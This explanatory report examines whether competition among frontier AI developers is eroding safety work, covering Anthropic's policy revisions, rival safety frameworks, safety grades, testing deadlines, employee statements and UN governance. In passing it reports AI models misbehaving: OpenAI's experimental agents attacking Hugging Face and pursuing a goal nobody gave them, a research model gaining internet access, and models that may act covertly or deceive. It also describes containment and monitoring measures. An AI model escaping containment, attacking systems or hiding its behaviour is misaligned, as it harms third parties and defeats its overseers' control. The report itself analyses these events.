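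Karnofsky expected the old policy to require something close to that protection within about two years. He saw no way to provide it except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The policy also gave staff a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could stop the company's work.

Anthropic now lists both the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what others do and those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on the threat. It thinks the industry would need a strong argument that even such a team could not get dangerous help by tricking the model or stealing it.

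The gap between the two lists is unusually direct evidence about competition. Outsiders normally have to guess what a developer would do without rivals, but Anthropic has written down what it cannot promise while its rivals are free to do less. This is evidence only about promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the new text alone does not show that safety work shrank. Some of the stricter measures may also be impossible for now, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

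Anthropic's argument also depends on a stronger assumption than those in the race models. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone still reduces the risk, though it achieves only about a quarter of the possible reduction. Pausing alone would make the world less safe only if Anthropic's presence at the front prevents more danger than its speed adds. That could be true if other companies copy its safeguards or if its research needs the strongest models, but Anthropic is poorly placed to judge whether it is, because it earns billions from staying at the front.

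The critics' best reply is that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke commitments and so made later agreements harder to reach, both between laboratories and with governments. He credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revision if others did not make similar commitments, but concedes that Anthropic let people think it had bound itself.

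The critics are largely right about the 2023 text. In its footnote, Anthropic rejected other companies' models as an excuse, and the emergency exception was far too narrow to cover the situation Anthropic now describes. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, Anthropic described its protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and said the pause was perhaps their most notable feature. Karnofsky's answer fits the 2024 version better, although that version's wider exception was also in a footnote.

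Another drawback of the change is that a pause commitment matters most when rivals are racing, since a company in a calm market gives up little by waiting. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they thought a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led governments to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would have seen it as a false alarm because the evidence is so ambiguous. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but ended up preferring an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

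### Goals, reports and conditional delays

In place of the pause, Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, its models' behaviour, safeguards against misuse and public policy. It calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic announced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This goal is easier to check than a promise to be responsible because it has a date and a test, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

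The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of released models and certain internal ones, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a series of claims, such as that severe hidden misbehaviour is very unlikely. It also includes a section on why these claims might be wrong, for instance because the models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

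Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund therefore describe Anthropic as still "grading its own homework". They would have liked it to commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap.

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to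 copy any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

If Anthropic and two rivals are level and one rival is careless, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. Yet a race to the bottom is most likely in that situation. In a second post, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that nothing in version 3.0 is really a commitment, because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes.

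Four revisions followed in less than five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, includes a sentence added in April saying that the company would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Other changes tightened supervision by letting the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring it to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising a completely unredacted report to every employee with ordinary clearance, and now promises one to at least 200 people.

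### Reaching the threshold

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Under the July 2026 version, this threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of AI grows 9-fold a year, and at double speed it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

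METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

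On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and recording all critical development work so that AI can search the records for threats, but they do not include a pause.

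Anthropic gave up its promise shortly before keeping it might have become expensive. Under the old policy, the company might have had to choose in November between pausing and invoking its exception. When Karnofsky wrote in February, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such abilities within two years, and the company announced less than nine months later that it had met the revised threshold. Because Anthropic had redefined the threshold in the meantime, nobody can be sure that the old one would have applied.

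Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month pause in releases could therefore be expensive, because every model the company sold would be older than that and customers could move to rivals' newer ones. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it compared with rivals that do not adopt them.

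In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for the AI industry to slow down together (Amodei, 2026). He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but supports *pacing*, or deliberately developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. He proposes a law with speed limits and describes a commercial race to the bottom as "very real". He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

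### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A year before Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their safety policies depend partly on what rivals do. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has dangerous abilities but lacks comparable protection. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It adds that its own use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

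| | What allows weaker safeguards | Limits on weakening them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None listed in the clause |
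| Anthropic (2026) | The strictest safeguards are not promised in the first place | Existing protections stay; delays promised only in the two cases in Appendix A |

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding written conditions, but they are weaker than they appear. If OpenAI's protections rated 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Another careful company with the same clause could do likewise, so the least careful developer would determine the minimum for everyone, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk is also easy to meet once a dangerous system is on the market, because a second one adds less danger than the first.

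These clauses show that the companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but they are not evidence that any company has done what its clause allows. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may have changed.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, grades AI developers twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, "existential safety", covers plans for keeping control of extremely powerful AI. The highest possible score is 4.3.

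| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
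| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute adds on its website that some of the four cite conditions about competitors. It advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Readers can confirm the finding for Anthropic by comparing versions of its policy.

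The grades are averages of expert opinion about what companies publish, disclose and are known to have done up to 3 June 2026. Reviewers chose their own weights and judged against an absolute standard. A grade therefore does not measure how much harm a company has caused, or how careful it would have been without competitors. The overall grade can also stay the same despite an important change. Anthropic got a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, and again after withdrawing its pause commitment.

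Openness probably affects the scores a good deal. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to reward, so a developer that did good safety work but kept it private would score poorly.

The institute and its reviewers have strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share serious worries about advanced AI. The institute openly uses the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and a company can get top marks without earning its approval. In November it published a statement by well-known figures condemning Anthropic for working towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*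 (2026). A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+.

Mistral, the French company in last place, objected that the method penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It told Axios that its customers can add the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some force for indicators that assume the developer runs the model and can watch how people use it. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous abilities before release, and Mistral had no full framework. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

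### How much goes to safety

The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 the two leaders of that research resigned and OpenAI dissolved their team. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much it provided.

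OpenAI's promise covered 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, not whatever it bought later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total computing power as the total grew. If capacity grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2 percent.

There appears to be no public figure for the share of staff, money or computing power that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind now gives to safety. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose accounts do not list safety research separately. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for ensuring that safety work gets "sufficient resources", but does not specify an amount.

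Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 2027. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would equal 1.4 percent of that year's amount. But the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run safety tests, so these figures do not show how much goes to each use.

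Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can test the claim that safety's share is falling. Testing time is also a resource, and some outside testers complain of getting less of it. A company could settle part of the argument by publishing annual figures, with fixed definitions, on how it divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. These figures would reveal some commercial information, but much less than publishing its training methods would.

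### Holding back a model, stopping work

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research institute, later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear from the evidence how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

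This restraint came before harm occurred, and it protected people who were not Anthropic's customers. The company's policy did not require it, because Version 3.0, then weeks old, had no threshold for cyberattacks. A company can therefore be more or less careful than its written rules require, and an audit of the rules alone would miss the difference.

Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors when it showed this restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is well ahead can take more precautions, and a seven-month lead gave Anthropic some room to do so. It may also have given up little commercially, since the organisations with early access were potential customers and a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November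 it was still limiting another version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, according to Observer.

OpenAI's first two pauses of 2026 were both reactions to failures of containment. On 18 August, the month after its experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI began it after a research model gained limited access to the internet, which was apparently a much less serious failure than July's attack.

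OpenAI said in November that the second pause led to lasting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI did all this without waiting for its competitors to pause. That counts against the strongest version of the argument that no company can stop alone, at least for stops of up to two weeks. A stop that short sets a company back less than the months or years that Karnofsky thought the old Anthropic policy might demand, and a company that has just had a public accident also has a reputational reason to stop. None of these cases shows a frontier developer giving up its competitive position for safety.

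## What insiders, outside testers and the public say

Developers rarely publish how long they test each model, so most of what outsiders know comes from the testers. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers at the company said it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies one of the models as o3.

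OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and used automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. That answer is partly reasonable, since a week may be enough if software can run in an afternoon the checks that once took a team a month. But some dangers turn up late in testing. A source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. A team with five days would have to work about twelve times as fast to do the same amount of testing.

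The timing is consistent with competition crowding out safety testing. OpenAI began testing GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT started the race for customers, and by 2025 Google, Meta and xAI were close competitors. However, OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, and a modest update needs less testing than a new generation.

### Testers who depend on goodwill

The complaint has since spread beyond OpenAI. Some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the limit on requests keeps them from finishing a large evaluation before the release.

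Tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 50 of them could cost up to $5 million before anyone ran it. A frontier developer told Canal that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet.

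Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies admit them voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Testers who fear losing access probably complain less in public than in private. But a company like EquiStamp sells evaluations and would gain if developers bought more of them. Testers know firsthand how much time they had, but they can only guess why a company set the deadline.

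More time before release would not remove every risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start during training, because a model that pursues the wrong goals can do harm before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

Outside testers have gained some access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, covering its training as well as its finished models, and by November it had begun working with them. OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too. These arrangements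 address Hobbhahn's point better than a longer deadline would, but they are voluntary, so evaluators still depend on the companies' goodwill.

The public will learn little about some of the government's checks. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models.

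### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several rival developers published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers worry that once AI can do AI research, its abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them.

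The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signers, said they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day and later reached 1,324, the figure that the blogger Simon Willison gives. A count from the first evening, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

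| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is especially rough because the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Some of them may never have seen the statement, so the lack of a signature is not evidence that they disagreed. Mowshowitz notes that well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues. But recruiters and salespeople also signed, so the total is not a count of experts.

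Signing was also less risky than it might appear, and the statement is closer to an admission by the industry than to a protest by its staff. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording.

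The signers admit that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They do not say that any company has cut its safety work. A few went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks to raise the stakes and worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Carroll is in a position to see such a lag, but described it as a fear about the future.

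Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement far too mild. He argued that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that if they disagreed this way about a bridge's safety, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have preferred stronger language but thinks the vagueness was necessary to get so many signatures. If so, the statement probably understates how worried many signatories are.

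### Amodei's case for slowing down together

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

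People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

His plan starts with the embedded evaluators. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation between rivals difficult. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, which lets outsiders watch the company's work but does not slow it down.

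Nolan reports the usual explanation, that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Events in 2026 provide a partial test. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, yet its annualised sales rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. A developer can evidently survive a few weeks without its best models on the market. However, officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could continue its research throughout. A year of slower research while rivals continued at full speed would be a much harder test.

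To slow down together, each company needs to know that the others have slowed. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at companies that admit them, but China and the United States seem much less likely to let each other's inspectors in.

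Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and called the fear of AI a hoax. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord two weeks later. In China, the *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

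### Protection from rivals, or from danger

David Sacks and other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out, a practice economists call regulatory capture. Sacks says a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argues that new models would have to wait for approval, while China's would not.

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies can afford independent testing and complicated compliance rules, and that a power to block unsafe models would threaten open-source ones. A required test that cost $5 million would take half the yearly revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's.

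Kahn describes a post in which Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. Under such rules, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. Miller's objection would then matter mostly for companies just behind the leaders, which might be large enough to be covered but have much less money than the leaders.

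Speed limits could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on their design. Followers could catch up if the limits applied only to the most capable models, but the leader would keep its lead if they slowed everyone equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but sees this as a reason to doubt that the industry should police itself.

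Some signers resent the suspicion. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still favour rules that suit their employer. A company's financial interest in a rule also does not show that the danger is imaginary. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to read the details of a proposed rule closely, but it is weak evidence about whether safety work is falling behind.

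Other critics say companies don't need the government's permission to be careful. A September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published urged companies to negotiate a common pace immediately, with independent checks, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree on, but it does not stop a company from moving its own staff and chips to safety research.

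Mowshowitz thinks that every laboratory is "massively underinvesting" in safety and would benefit commercially from doing more, because customers would buy and use more AI. If so, competition doesn't fully explain the underinvestment, since a company that judged its own interests correctly would already be spending more. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes that a leader can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in it.

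### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July statement, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

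"If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports. The year's most widely read warning about the AI race is therefore a prediction that competition will crowd out safety, made by someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

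Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply deserves more weight than most insiders' remarks because he knows the safety research well and the admission was awkward for an employer preparing to sell shares. It supports the worry that safety research lags behind capability, but it does not show that competition caused the lag.

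Coxon's finances do not suggest that he spoke for profit. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* and which would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Some critics see his exit as part of a coordinated campaign for rules that favour the biggest companies. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had made the decision alone and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. Those advocates quickly spread his message. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say privately.

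By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its two pauses that summer and autumn support the claim that it slows down, although both followed failures. Robinson's job gave him a closer view of safety work than Coxon's did, but a broken culture can have causes other than commercial pressure.

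On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. Coxon has since become less certain about leaving, and told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research and that he might go back. If many safety researchers took Bengio's advice, safety work could shrink even at a company willing to pay for it. People who leave can speak more freely, but they are more likely than their colleagues to have been unhappy. Those who stay often own shares, and may believe in the company partly because they chose to remain.

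### What the public thinks

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll appeared a month after Coxon's warning, so the publicity may have affected the result.

Members of the public have no commercial interest in the outcome comparable to a developer's, and a properly drawn sample is not self-selected, as the signatories of a petition are. But they know far less about what happens inside the companies. Although they can say how fast they want AI to develop, and a majority this large gives politicians a reason to listen, their answers cannot show how much testing a model received or whether it would have received more if the developer had faced less competition.

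## What the United Nations has set up

Politicians who want to act on public worry about AI face companies that sell the same models almost everywhere. The United Nations is the one organisation in which nearly every government has an equal vote. Its members have adopted several texts on AI since 2021, none of which creates a legal duty for frontier developers.

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can decide the UN's own affairs, such as its budget or the membership of a panel. Its resolutions on everything else are only recommendations, even when no state objects. The Security Council can bind states when it finds a threat to peace, but the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models, can each veto its decisions. A UN agency can make recommendations to its members, and a panel of experts can only report its findings. Companies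 have no vote in any of these bodies, and binding UN decisions, like treaties, normally apply to them only through national law.

| Text | Main request | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Ethical rules for AI | Members must put it before their own authorities and report back |
| US-led Assembly resolution (March 2024) | Safe AI that serves development | Nothing |
| China-led Assembly resolution (July 2024) | Help for developing countries to build and use AI | Nothing |
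| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Shared digital aims, including a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | Further negotiation within the UN |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Sets up the panel and the dialogue | Work by UN bodies, none by states or companies |

### UNESCO's Recommendation and two Assembly resolutions

The members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people must remain responsible for what AI systems do. The recommendation also includes guidance for companies, but UNESCO has no power to inspect them. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

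UNESCO designed a readiness assessment to help governments apply the Recommendation. It examines a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, records the Maldives' minister saying that the country had completed the first assessment in South Asia. Chad's minister said at the same meeting that his country had signed up to the Recommendation but still had no general framework for AI. The assessments can show a government what it lacks, but not how well a developer tests its models.

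In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. It concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI "for sustainable development" and does not cover military uses. Its strongest passage calls on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which presents the views of five civil society coalitions, treats this as an explicit call for bans or moratoria. That reading goes further than the text, which urges restraint but does not list any forbidden systems or specify who would judge them.

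China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024 with American support. It focuses on helping developing countries gain skills, computing power and access to AI. In it, the Assembly also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a pointed request while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Both powers could support both resolutions, presumably because neither required them to change anything.

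### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none.

The advisers proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training, a fund, a framework for data and a small office inside the UN. They also considered an international agency with powers to verify and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage. They thought governments might need to consider one if the risks became more serious.

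Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that same month. Negotiating the details took another 11 months. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly asked the Panel for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and limited both bodies to non-military AI. It set the first two sessions of the Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to a passage reproduced in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

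The military exclusion made agreement easier, but it leaves out one of the strongest reasons governments have to race. A state that fears a rival's AI-guided weapons may tolerate risks in its own industry that it would otherwise forbid, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is allowed to examine that trade-off.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

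### What the Scientific Panel found

The Panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate from the Philippines. The members, who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, describe the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full.

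The Panel finds that companies largely design the tests their own models must pass. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers have begun holding back models that exceed certain danger thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The Panel also reports that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Later the same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

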